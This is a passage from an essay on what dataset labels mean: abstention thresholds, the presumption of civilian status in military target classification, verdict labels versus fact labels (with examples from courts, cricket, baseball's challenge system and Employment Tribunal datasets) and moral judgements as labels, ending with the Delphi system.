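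Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models may force a decision when they should preserve the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.6% and 7.4% on cases where the image, the text and the two together were all insufficient. But a model that always forced a decision should have done very well on cases where each of the three was sufficient, and the two models scored only 16.2% and 8.2% on those. Inconsistent answers about the three kinds of evidence would explain the scores better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

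The experts removed any case that was still ambiguous after their review. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it also means the set covers missing context and largely leaves out borderline and contested cases. A model could score 100 and still be unable to recognise a borderline or contested case.

### Chow's rule for abstention

A classifier can also abstain, and C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when it should. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and abstention has a loss of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. The classifier should assign the positive class if that class's probability is above 1 − *c*, assign the negative class if it is below *c*, and abstain in between. If *c* is 0.2, it abstains between 0.2 and 0.8.

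Chow's threshold doesn't distinguish between types of error, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out, but the same reasoning works when they have different costs. Let a false positive cost 20, a false negative 1 and abstention 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the case is positive, the expected costs are:

assign the positive class: 20 × (1 − *p*)

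assign the negative class: 1 × *p*

abstain: 0.5

The positive class is cheaper than abstention when 20 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.5, which means that *p* is above 0.975. The negative class is cheaper when *p* is below 0.5. Between these values the classifier should abstain:

| *p* | Positive | Negative | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.5 | negative |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | abstain |
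| 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.5 | abstain |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.5 | positive |

If the classifier could not abstain, it would assign the positive class at probabilities above 20/21, or about 0.952. Allowing it to abstain therefore raises the threshold for a positive label only slightly. It abstains mostly on cases that it would otherwise have labelled negative.

The loss of 0.5 for abstaining assumes that something useful happens next, such as a second look by an analyst. If nobody has time for that look, or if the next program treats every abstention as a possible target, the figure is wrong and so are the thresholds. The model's probabilities must also fall on the correct side of each threshold. They don't need to be exact, but a threshold of 0.975 leaves little room for overconfidence. A model that reports 0.98 when the true figure is 0.90 will assign the positive class at an expected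 loss of 2, four times the loss from abstaining.

Applying the rule separately under each reading gives sensible results for the man with the closed crates. His probability of being targetable is 0.35 on the ICRC's reading, so the classifier should label him "protected". On the American reading it is 0.72, so the classifier should abstain and someone should try to find out what he is carrying.

The rule fails if the probability combines the two readings. In the earlier example, two allied armies labelled cooks differently, and a model trained on their labels output 0.75. With the penalties above, the model would abstain on every cook, but a second look would reveal nothing new because everyone already agrees about what the cooks do. If the army with the broad reading had contributed 98 of every 100 pictures, the model would output 0.98 and label every cook "targetable", even though the law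 and the cooks' work were unchanged.

The penalties for errors also depend on the definition. A false positive carries a penalty of 20 because it may kill someone the law protects, and the lawyers dispute whether the law protects the cook. As with majority votes, one could instead ask how a court would decide, but that helps only if a court is likely to rule.

### Track identities, casualty records and cytology

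People who must act on incomplete information have developed finer categories than "unsure". NATO and American forces assign a standard identity to each track, which is an aircraft, ship or other contact on their displays. "Pending" means that nobody has evaluated the track yet, and "unknown" means that someone has evaluated it but could not identify it. "Assumed friend" and "suspect" mean that the evidence suggests the track is friendly or hostile, respectively. The other identities are "friend", "neutral" and "hostile".

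Annotation files rarely separate "pending" from "unknown", although an empty field can mean either. Operators also revise the identities they assign as information comes in, so training a model only on the final identities discards the stages at which they were still in doubt. The scheme has no way to record a contested case, such as a ship that one ally considers hostile and another considers neutral on the same facts.

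Identifying an aircraft as an enemy also differs from having permission to fire, which depends on the rules of engagement. American radio codes therefore use "bandit" for an aircraft identified as an enemy, with no implied authority to attack it, and "hostile" for one that the crew may engage. "Hostile" on the display doesn't include that permission, so a dataset that merged the two uses of the word would mix descriptions with permissions.

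The word "contested" can be similarly misleading in casualty records. Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian harm from military action, grades reported incidents as "confirmed", "fair", "weak", "contested" or "discounted". It uses "contested" when there are competing claims about who was responsible, for instance because two air forces were bombing the same town. This is usually a factual dispute that flight records might settle, so an engineer who treated the grade as a sign of disagreement over the meaning of "civilian" would misread it.

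The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem records whether each Palestinian killed by Israeli forces took part in the hostilities, and uses a separate category when it can't establish this. In its figures for the Gaza offensive of December 2008 and January 2009, 330 of the 1,387 dead had taken part, 773 had not, and 36 were undetermined. It listed the other 248, who were police officers, separately. Israel argued that the police were part of Hamas's fighting forces, while a United Nations inquiry considered the police killed in the opening strikes to be civilians who were not taking part in the hostilities.

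That separate line is valuable because the dispute affected far more people than the missing evidence did. Counting the police among those who took no part raises that group's share from 56% to 74%. If B'Tselem had listed the police as "unknown", readers would have thought it lacked information about 284 people, when for most of them the main difficulty was how to classify a police force run by one of the parties.

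Cytologists, who diagnose disease from loose cells, link each doubtful category to a next step. The Bethesda system for thyroid needle samples has six categories. A sample is "nondiagnostic" if it has too few well-preserved cells to judge, usually fewer than six groups of at least ten, and the doctor will normally take another. "Atypia of undetermined significance" means there are enough cells but they look neither clearly benign nor clearly suspicious. The doctor may repeat the sample, order a genetic test, watch the nodule or remove part of the gland. The 2023 edition gives an average cancer risk of about 13% for nondiagnostic samples, 22% for atypia and 74% for "suspicious for malignancy".

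The system also advises laboratories to keep atypia, a category for uncertain samples, to about 10% of the total. Without such a limit, a cautious pathologist could put every difficult slide in it and leave the surgeon with no guidance. But a limit can also push people to give confident answers when they are unsure. This would be a risk in a dataset of military videos, where half the material may be too poor to label.

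### The presumption of civilian status

In the law of armed conflict, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian" (Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1)).

The ICRC applies the presumption of protection to conduct as well as status. It reasons that civilians are protected as a general rule, which holds until the conditions for an exception are met. If there is doubt whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities, or whether he has become a member of an armed group, the attacker must presume that he is protected. The attacker must still verify the target, and must call off an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

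Not every doubt counts. According to the ICRC, the standard can't be as strict as in a criminal trial and has to reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances, including the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. It gives no percentage. A crew that can safely watch the farmhouse for another hour should need more certainty than soldiers who think the crates are about to supply a mortar aimed at them.

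It is less clear whether the presumption covers doubt about the law. The ICRC's wording might include it, since it refers to whether conduct "qualifies" as direct participation. The man carrying ammunition for general stock would then be protected because experts disagree about whether his conduct qualifies. But the presumption can only settle a case for someone who is undecided about the law. A US Department of Defense lawyer who is sure of the broad reading has no doubt to resolve, so the presumption can't settle a dispute between that lawyer and someone equally sure of a different reading.

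The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and earlier editions of its *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. The Department of Defense changed this position on 31 July 2023. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham explain in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that the manual now recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual also stresses that the law doesn't prevent commanders from making timely decisions.

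Leins and Durham focus on the phrase "available information". Much of that information now comes from companies, such as commercial satellite operators, and Leins and Durham ask who is responsible if the data are inaccurate or someone has tampered with them. In a labelled dataset, the label "no indication of a military objective" may therefore depend more on the sources than on the person. An army with three satellites and an informant may have grounds to attack a man, while an army with only one blurred photograph of him must presume he is a civilian.

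### Storing the presumption as a label

There are two good arguments for labelling people "civilian" whenever their status is in doubt. First, if the class means "the law forbids attacking this person on the information we have", these people belong to it, and the label is correct. The second argument is practical. A program might remove everyone labelled "civilian" from a list of possible targets and leave the rest. People labelled "unknown" would then stay on the list, so a label meant to express doubt would expose them to attack.

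But if the class is meant to describe what people are, presuming that doubtful people are civilians puts false labels in the file. Suppose annotators examine 1,000 people and identify 700 as civilians and 100 as fighters. The other 200 are doubtful, and 60 of them are in fact fighters. If the project labels all 200 "civilian", the file contains 100 fighters instead of 160. A model trained on it will assign almost no probability of being a fighter to people who resemble the doubtful group, although the true share is 30%. If an improved model correctly identifies the 60, a test that uses these labels will count them as false positives.

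A commander deciding whether to attack one of these people should probably hold fire at either figure. But guards deciding whom to search and patrols deciding how to approach a house need to know that the figure is 30%. The false certainty also weakens the duty to investigate, because an analyst who reads "civilian" has less reason to look again than one who reads "unknown". Cytologists similarly don't record a doubtful sample as benign, even when they decide not to treat the patient.

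There is a serious danger that "unknown" will be treated as permission to attack, but a builder can remove it without falsifying anyone's status by recording "unknown" in the status field and "no attack on present information" in a separate action field. Any program that proposes targets should then require a positive finding that attack is lawful, so that an empty or doubtful field keeps a person off the list. The presumption then applies when somebody has to decide whether to attack, as the law intends.

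The entry in the action field needs a date and a note of the information behind it, and nobody should copy it to a different situation. The required certainty depends partly on urgency and on the harm a mistake could do, so the same video of a man might be enough to justify an attack during an assault on the army's own position, but not enough to justify one when the position is not under threat.

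## Labels as authoritative verdicts or as descriptions of fact

Suppose a commander forbids an attack on a man whose status is in doubt. The label "no attack" is correct because the commander gave that order, but the label "civilian" is correct only if the man is a civilian, whatever the commander thinks. Many legal words can be read either as recording a decision or as describing a fact, and nobody can tell whether a label that uses one is correct until the dataset's builder picks a reading.

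A verdict label is correct because an authorised person or body decided so, while a fact label is correct only if it matches a state of affairs that doesn't depend on anyone's decision. When a woman is tried for burglary, "convicted" is a verdict label. It becomes true of her when the court convicts her, and it stays true even if somebody else confesses the next day, at least until a court quashes the conviction. "Committed the burglary" is a fact label, because it was already true or false on the night of the break-in and the jury can only try to find out which.

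Suppose that 70 of 100 defendants committed the crimes they are accused of, and that the courts convict 64 of those 70 and 1 of the other 30. A list of defendants who were convicted will have 65 names, and a list of those who committed the crimes will have 70. The two lists disagree about 7 people, though both are correct. But an engineer who names the class "offender" and fills it from court records will mislabel those 7 people, and can't tell from the records which ones they are.

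### What a verdict does

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin studies utterances that perform an act, such as promising or appointing. He separates verdictives, which exercise judgement, from exercitives, which exercise power. A jury that finds someone guilty gives a verdictive, and a judge who then sends her to prison uses an exercitive. The jury's finding can be correct or incorrect, while the prison sentence can be too harsh but not false.

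Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* explains how decisions create facts. His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a piece of paper works as a twenty-euro note only because people collectively accept that it has that status. People often create such a status by declaration, which makes something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairman ends a meeting by announcing that it has ended.

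An umpire who tells a player "You're out" seems both to describe what happened and to settle it. Searle called such utterances assertive declarations. He thought institutions need them because the argument over the truth has to stop somewhere before the next step can begin. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, discusses a problem raised by the legal theorist Dick Ruiter. If a judge declares an innocent man guilty and the declaration makes him guilty, the judge's false statement becomes true. The paper's solution is that the judge both settles the dispute between the parties and defends the claim that his decision is right in law. The settlement can stand even if the claim is false, so a dataset needs separate fields for "found guilty" and "guilty".

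How much those fields are likely to differ depends on the procedure. The political philosopher John Rawls called a procedure pure if there is no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure. In a fair lottery, for example, whoever wins is the right winner. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure because there is an independent standard (the guilty should be convicted and the innocent acquitted) and no procedure is sure to meet it. Knowing that the draw was fair is enough to check the label "lottery winner", but anyone using convictions as labels for who committed crimes also needs some idea of how often trials reach the wrong verdict.

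### From legal authority to correct label

Researchers who build datasets from court decisions usually treat the decision as the ground truth. One can defend this in three steps:

1. The category is a legal one, such as "unfairly dismissed".
2. The law gives an authority, such as a tribunal, the power to decide whether the category applies.
3. The authority's decision therefore fixes the correct label.

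The argument works for "bankrupt", since nobody in England is bankrupt until an authorised official makes a bankruptcy order. "Unfairly dismissed" is a harder case, because the tribunal must apply a legal test and may misapply it.

H. L. A. Hart examined the same inference using the example of a game. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines players who at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. The game then acquires an official scorer whose rulings are final, so a player's own count no longer affects the result. The scoring rule does not change, however, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though he was wrong to record it.

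Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer can't make a mistake, because there is nothing for him to get right. Players of this game can only predict what the scorer will announce, whereas a cricketer who counts the runs is applying the scoring rule unofficially.

Step 3 of the argument is therefore ambiguous. A final decision settles which label people must act on, but it makes that label correct only if belonging to the category means being declared a member, as with "bankrupt", or if no rule binds the person deciding. Hart adds that a game survives a few bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players accept it, they are no longer playing cricket. An annotation project can drift in the same way if its arbiter stops following the guideline.

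American judges have expressed both views of their own authority. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court's members are "infallible only because we are final", as quoted in *The Claim of Judicial Finality in the United States* (Fisher, 2022). Fisher disputes even that the Court is final. In 1993, Chief Justice William Rehnquist called the judicial system fallible, like the people who run it. POGO (2018), an American watchdog group, describes the 1953 case *Reynolds*, in which the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report as secret. According to POGO, when the plaintiffs finally obtained the report, they found no secrets in it but plenty of evidence of negligence. The Court declined to take the case again. The label "privileged" is still correct as a record of the Court's decision, but on POGO's account the label "contained secrets" was never true.

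The legal theorist Andrej Kristan thinks Hart's distinction leads to a contradiction. *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* argues that if a final decision is binding but legally wrong, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. The contradiction may be only verbal, because "correct" describes a citizen's obedience in one place and a judge's reading of the law in the other. But Kristan considers three ways to avoid the contradiction and finds that none supports Hart's distinction. In a later chapter, *Another way to meet Hart's challenge* (Kristan, 2018), he proposes that final decisions are not legally fallible at all. On this view, judges purport to agree with the authoritative sources of law, and a critic challenges that presupposition. Accepting this view makes little practical difference, because a builder should still store the critics' challenge separately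 from the decision.

A ruling can also depart from the facts without being a mistake. Lenta and Beck (2006), in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, note that a cricket umpire must give a batsman "not out" if the fielders don't appeal, even when he is in fact out. They also discuss Colin Radford's puzzle, in which a ball strikes a batsman's leg in front of the stumps and a fielder catches it before it lands. The batsman is out caught if the ball touched his bat first, and out leg before wicket if it didn't. The umpire is certain that one of these happened but can't tell which. The laws require certainty about a particular one, so it seems he must rule "not out". Lenta and Beck consider that result unfair, though the umpire who reaches it has followed the laws. A jury likewise decides correctly when it acquits a guilty woman because the evidence is too weak. Using "acquitted" as a label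 for "innocent" misreads the verdict, since the jury didn't have to find her innocent.

### Whether hard cases have right answers

Hart's scorer can be wrong because most cases fall within the settled core of the scoring rule. Hart thinks officials have to choose at the edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses. It may not settle whether a child may drive an electric toy car there, because nobody who made the rule thought of toy cars or decided how much quiet to give up for the children's pleasure. A judge can defend his answer by comparing toy cars with the plain cases, but he is partly making the rule as he applies it.

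The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free in this way. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The judges wrote as if they were finding out what the law required. If they had invented a new law and applied it to past events, the losing side would have had a fair complaint.

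Dworkin also distinguished three meanings of "discretion". An official may have discretion because the decision takes judgement, because nobody can review it, or because no standard set by the relevant authority controls it. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men has discretion only in the first sense. A sergeant told to take any five men he likes has it in the third. Dworkin objected that Hart's theory gives judges this third kind of discretion. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, replies that the comparison relies on a chain of command. Hart was mostly concerned with courts that follow precedents from earlier courts at their own level, and such a court resembles neither sergeant. Shiner nevertheless thinks Hart invited the objection by writing of "gaps" and "areas left open".

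Dworkin's point about principles doesn't defeat the argument for indeterminacy, because principles conflict and the law may contain no scale for weighing them. A judge who puts free inheritance above the rule against profiting from wrongdoing need not have misread any source. Dworkin replied that being unable to prove which judge is right doesn't show that neither is. This is a good reply to anyone who infers indeterminacy merely from disagreement, since people also disagree about questions that plainly have answers. But it doesn't establish that every hard case has an answer, and it gives an annotator no way to find one. Galeza reports a list of six approaches to the question, in which only Dworkin and lawyers in the civil-law tradition deny that judges make new law, though this doesn't prove that the majority is right.

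The dispute affects what a dataset should store about the toy car. Suppose annotators labelled 30 photographs of such cars in 2022, and in 2024 the country's highest court ruled that they are vehicles. If Dworkin is right, the photographs already had a correct label in 2022. The ruling is strong evidence of what that label was, but a model that outputs "not a vehicle" might be right and the court wrong. On Hart's view, assuming that toy cars lie at the edge of the rule, both "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" were premature in 2022, and the accurate entry for that year is "undecided". The court then created a correct answer for its own case and, if its precedents bind, for later ones. Storing a dated entry with the ruling beside it works on either view. Overwriting the 2022 labels makes sense only if Dworkin is right or if the dataset's users don't need to know what the law was in 2022.

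### The strike zone in baseball

Court decisions can seldom be checked against a measurement, but a baseball umpire's ball and strike calls can. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone over home plate, and a ball otherwise. Traditionally, the umpire's call was final.

Newsday explains that the traditional rule-book strike zone is a three-dimensional space above the plate, and that a pitch crossing any part of it is a strike. Telemundo Nebraska's *Robot umpires are coming to MLB. Here's how they work* describes the zone umpires called in practice as tending towards an oval, whereas the written zone has corners. Anyone who wanted to grade umpires had to choose a standard. UmpScorecards, the website behind *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), used a flat zone at the front of the plate because it matched what viewers saw on television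 and was easy to compute. Its staff knew that this was not necessarily the real zone, so they counted only near-certain errors against an umpire.

In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting pitchers, catchers and batters challenge ball and strike calls, and camera measurements then determine the call. The league defines the strike zone as a flat rectangle in the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. Independent testers measure the players. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle's edge, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*. The league arrived at these numbers partly by negotiation. In minor-league tests the top was at 51% until pitchers complained, and the league raised it for 2024. For a six-foot batter, the change raised the top from 36.7 to 38.5 inches, so a pitch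 whose lower edge was at 37.5 inches went from ball to strike.

The choice of plane matters because pitches fall as they cross the plate. Here are three invented curveballs over the centre of the plate to a six-foot batter. Each drops 1.4 inches between the front and the middle of the plate, and another 1.4 inches by the back. All three standards use the new top and bottom, 38.5 and 19.4 inches, so that they differ only in depth.

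| Pitch | Height in inches at front / middle / back | Rule-book solid | Flat zone at front | Flat zone in middle (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | top of ball at 20.2 / 18.8 / 17.4 | strike | strike | ball |
| High | bottom of ball at 39.5 / 38.1 / 36.7 | strike | ball | strike |
| Higher | bottom of ball at 40.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | strike | ball | ball |

An umpire who calls all three pitches strikes is right every time under the rule book's three-dimensional strike zone. Under either flat zone he is right only once, and the pitch he gets right is different for each. A better camera couldn't show which score is the true one, because the ball's path is the same under all three standards.

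UmpScorecards now grades umpires by the 2026 rectangle, which it treats as a "formal redefinition" of a strike because the system can overturn calls that don't match it. It expects measured accuracy to fall. Removing the old margin of error counts another 1.5 pitches in every 100 as mistakes, and applying the new zone to earlier seasons lowers accuracy by about another half point. Newsday cites an UmpScorecards figure of roughly 94% for major-league umpires, so the same calls would score about 92%. UmpScorecards has kept data from before 2026 on the old standard, and Baseball Savant (2026), the league's statistics site, likewise shows each pitch against the zone in use at the time. This makes seasons harder to compare, but it avoids marking umpires wrong under a zone they hadn't been asked to apply.

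Early results from the 2026 baseball season show why overturned decisions are a poor measure of error. By about mid-June, players had challenged 4,452 regular-season calls and the system had overturned 2,373 of them (53.3%), according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). That rate overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge only calls they doubt, and a team that loses two challenges usually has none left. The rate also depends on who makes the challenge. Catchers won 59.4% of their challenges, batters 47.4% and pitchers 34.8%.

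Under the new system, a wrong call that nobody challenges still stands and counts towards the score. The cameras are also a scorer in Hart's sense, because their ruling would decide the pitch even if they misplaced the ball by half an inch and so got the call wrong by the league's own definition. A useful pitch dataset would therefore store the umpire's call, the ruling after any challenge, the measured path of the ball and the standard in force that day. A model that simulates games needs the ruling, and one that grades umpires needs the path and the standard.

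### Datasets built from court decisions

Whether an employer dismissed someone unfairly cannot be observed directly, so researchers generally take labels for such cases from legal judgments. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, built a dataset of 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Each claim has the label "win", "loss" or "other". The language model DeepSeek labelled the training claims, and a human expert who had the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims.

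The expert's instructions describe these test labels as the definitive "ground truth". The labels count a claim as a loss if the tribunal rejected it on its merits, but also if it was filed too late, the claimant withdrew it or the parties settled. A woman who accepted £20,000 from her employer to end the case is therefore in the same class as one whose claim the tribunal found baseless. The tribunal never decided whether her dismissal was unfair, so her "loss" label doesn't record a verdict. The expert recorded finer categories before the researchers merged them, and anyone studying how tribunals apply the law should use those.

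The expert has no authority to decide the claims. If a tribunal upheld a claim and she labelled it as lost, her label would be wrong. A label that records a verdict is therefore a fact label about the tribunal's decision, even when the tribunal misjudged what happened at work.

Watson and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models that seem to predict outcomes really do so. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from judgments that the tribunal wrote after deciding. Human reviewers found wording that gave away the result in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter. The researchers also identified 200 three-word phrases as giveaways, such as "claimant failed to". The scores below are F1 averaged over the three classes, on a scale from 0 to 100:

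| Who or what predicted the outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model, using all phrases | 62.3 |
| The same model trained on everything except the 200 giveaway phrases | 61.6 |
| A model using only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |

Phrases that give away the outcome were enough on their own to beat the students, so beating the students is no evidence of legal skill. The researchers find the score of 61.6 somewhat reassuring, because the model still found useful signals after those phrases were removed. But it is unclear how reassuring this is, because a language model picked out the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with it on only 53%. Some of the remaining phrases may therefore reveal the outcome too.

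Removing phrases does not solve the deeper problem that a summary drawn from a judgment presents the facts as the tribunal found them. If an employer says he warned a worker twice and the worker denies it, a judge who believes the employer may write that the worker "received two warnings". The summary would repeat that finding, while the worker's claim form would have contained her denial. A model trained on such summaries is given facts that the tribunal had not yet settled when a litigant would have wanted the prediction. Watson and colleagues would prefer documents written before the decision, but researchers in Britain can rarely get them.

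Even a perfect forecast would show only what the tribunal will do. Suppose tribunals wrongly reject good claims more often when the claimant has no lawyer. A program that advises claimants should learn this pattern, because it affects their chances. A program that helps judges decide should not, because it would then repeat the tribunals' mistakes while appearing to be an independent check on them. Both programs might train on the same judgments, but a "loss" label that is correct for advising claimants is sometimes wrong for helping judges.

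A judge can't sensibly decide a case by predicting her own decision. If judges nevertheless followed a program that predicts their decisions, and its makers retrained it on the resulting judgments, its measured accuracy would rise towards 100% whatever the law required. The tribunal would have ended up with scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, and the program would be the scorer.

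Labels for the correct decision have to come from elsewhere, for example from experienced judges who decide a sample of cases afresh from the full files. These judges may also err, and in what Hart calls the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies, they may be choosing an answer instead of finding one. Appeal rulings are easier to collect, but the losing party chooses whether to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often tribunals err.

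### "Declared hostile"

The argument for verdict labels fails at step 2 for targets in war, because usually no neutral body decides before an attack whether the target is lawful. The commander who applies the category belongs to one of the parties, whereas an employment tribunal is at least neutral between worker and employer.

Commanders make some formal decisions that resemble verdicts. In American practice, once an authorised commander has declared a force hostile, soldiers' orders allow them to attack its members without first seeing a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. "Declared hostile on 3 March" is therefore a sound verdict label, and it remains correct even if the declaration was a mistake. The declaration is closer to Austin's exercitives than to his verdictives, although a commander ought to exercise legal judgement before making it.

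*Who Counts as a Combatant*, an article on the American news site Military.com, argues that the declaration cannot also make the members lawful targets. Their legal status depends on their function and conduct when the attack takes place, and calling them "terrorists" or "narco-traffickers" does not change it. Hart's game suggests a reason, since a declaration by one side is like a player's own count of the score, and no rule of the law of war makes that declaration final for the opponent. If one did, an army could make a whole town a lawful target by announcing that the town was hostile, and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants would not restrain anyone.

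The article describes the relevant facts as objective, but the dispute over the armed group's cook shows that objective facts don't settle every case. Saying that the army's judgement isn't final doesn't settle the dispute either. The army may adopt the broad reading as a policy for its own soldiers, but an ally, a court or the cook's family has no duty to accept it.

The law of war provides for verdicts where there is time for them. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a captured fighter whose right to prisoner-of-war protection is in doubt keeps that protection until a "competent tribunal" has determined his status. The tribunal acts only after capture and belongs to the side that captured him. Courts sometimes try commanders for unlawful attacks years later. A conviction may establish that the victims were civilians, but an acquittal is weaker evidence of their status, since it may rest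 on what the commander reasonably believed.

Suppose an army declares a militia of 400 people hostile on 3 March and withdraws the declaration on 1 June to open talks, while the fighting continues. Of the 400, 250 have a lasting combat role and 150 only cook, drive or keep accounts. The label "declared hostile" is correct for all 400 in March and for none in June. The label "targetable under the ICRC's reading" is correct for the 250 in both months, as long as they keep their role. A classifier trained on the army's March list learns to predict "declared hostile", even if its engineers name the class "lawful target".

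## Moral judgements as labels

A court can decide whether helping someone to die is a crime, but nobody has the authority to decide whether it is morally wrong. Datasets contain labels such as "wrong", "cruel" and "unreasonable" that are not based on any official ruling. If such a label is correct, something else must make it correct.

### One label under four theories

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put this case to language models. Your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her end her life. You can assist or refuse. Suppose an annotator labels assisting "wrong". Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are, offers several accounts of that label:

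| Theory | What the label "wrong" records | Majority opinion is |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | evidence, if people judge such cases well |
| Relativism | that assisting breaks a particular society's standards | constitutive, if those standards are what most members accept |
| Expressivism | no fact, only the annotator's disapproval | irrelevant to whether assisting is wrong |
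| Constructivism | that a suitable procedure of reasoning would rule assisting out | evidence at most |

For a moral realist, labelling an act "wrong" makes a factual claim, which can be true or false. However, nobody can measure how accurately people judge such cases without already knowing some of the answers. The same problem arises with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter only if it assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

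For a relativist, what matters is the majority view in a society, and the annotators are only a sample of that society. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 20% in another think assisting is wrong. A project that hires 800 annotators from the first country and 200 from the second can expect 520 of the 1,000 to vote "wrong". If it hires 600 from the first and 400 from the second, it can expect 440, so the majority label changes even though nobody has changed their mind. A relativist would store a separate label for each country.

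On the philosopher A. J. Ayer's version of expressivism, moral judgements can't be true or false, so a vote is not evidence of anything moral. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn are willing to call moral judgements true, but they think calling a judgement true is simply endorsing it. On either version, the vote measures how many people disapprove, which may be all a company wants to know.

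Constructivists disagree about which procedure determines right and wrong. For T. M. Scanlon, helping someone die is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, so one good objection can outweigh a large majority. If disabled people could show that every such principle would put them under pressure to die, it would matter little that few annotators had thought of this.

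### "Cruel", "combatant" and "hate speech"

Another annotator might label a refusal "cruel". Cruelty is what Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. People who call an act cruel usually mean that it involves suffering, and they also condemn it. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because calling an act wrong condemns it without describing it.

A guideline can define the descriptive part of "cruel" on its own only if that part can be separated from the condemnation. R. M. Hare thought that such words could be divided in this way, but John McDowell doubted it, because someone who didn't share the concern behind the word might memorise past cases and still not know how to apply it to new ones. Dentists can cause a lot of pain without being cruel, and a cruel remark may cause very little. If McDowell is right, "causes severe suffering" is a poor substitute for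 "cruel", however carefully the guideline defines it. A project could test this by giving some annotators only the descriptive definition and comparing their labels on new cases with those of people who use the word normally.

In 1956 W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People use these words to praise an achievement with several parts, which they rank differently. They recognise a common model of the achievement and know that others dispute their use of the word. Two people can both be using the word "democracy" competently and still disagree about whether it applies to a country with fair elections and censored newspapers. A new definition would not settle their disagreement, because it would be one more position in it.

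"Combatant" belongs to neither group. An army's admirers and its enemies can both call the same soldiers combatants without praising or condemning them. The label has grave consequences, but that does not make it evaluative. States could settle disputes over its boundaries by treaty, which they could not do for "democracy".

"Hate speech" is thick in ordinary use, since people who apply it to a post both describe and condemn the post. It also meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, because people weigh the target, the intention and the likely harm differently and know that others disagree. But Gallie was writing about achievements that all sides value, so the term counts as essentially contested only if one drops that condition. The legal label "punishable under section 130 of the German Criminal Code" doesn't require a prosecutor to condemn the post, since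 she can apply the section even if she thinks it is a bad law. One of the section's elements, "hatred", may still be thick.

### Delphi and ETHICS

Delphi was a research system that answered questions about everyday conduct. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, taken unchanged from existing datasets. They report that Delphi predicted the "correct judgment" for 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for the language model GPT-3. But they say they don't endorse the correctness of particular judgements in the collection, so "correct" here means matching the crowdworkers' judgements.

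Jiang and colleagues argue that they needn't choose between metaethical theories. They follow a 1951 proposal by John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. If there are objective moral truths, refining common sense may lead to them, and if morality is a human construct, the patterns will give a representative picture of it. This describes Rawls's method reasonably well, but the dataset falls short of it in both respects, because the labels haven't been refined and the crowdworkers may not be representative. Jiang and colleagues accept that shared prejudices would survive in the labels, and they want to use general principles of justice as a check.

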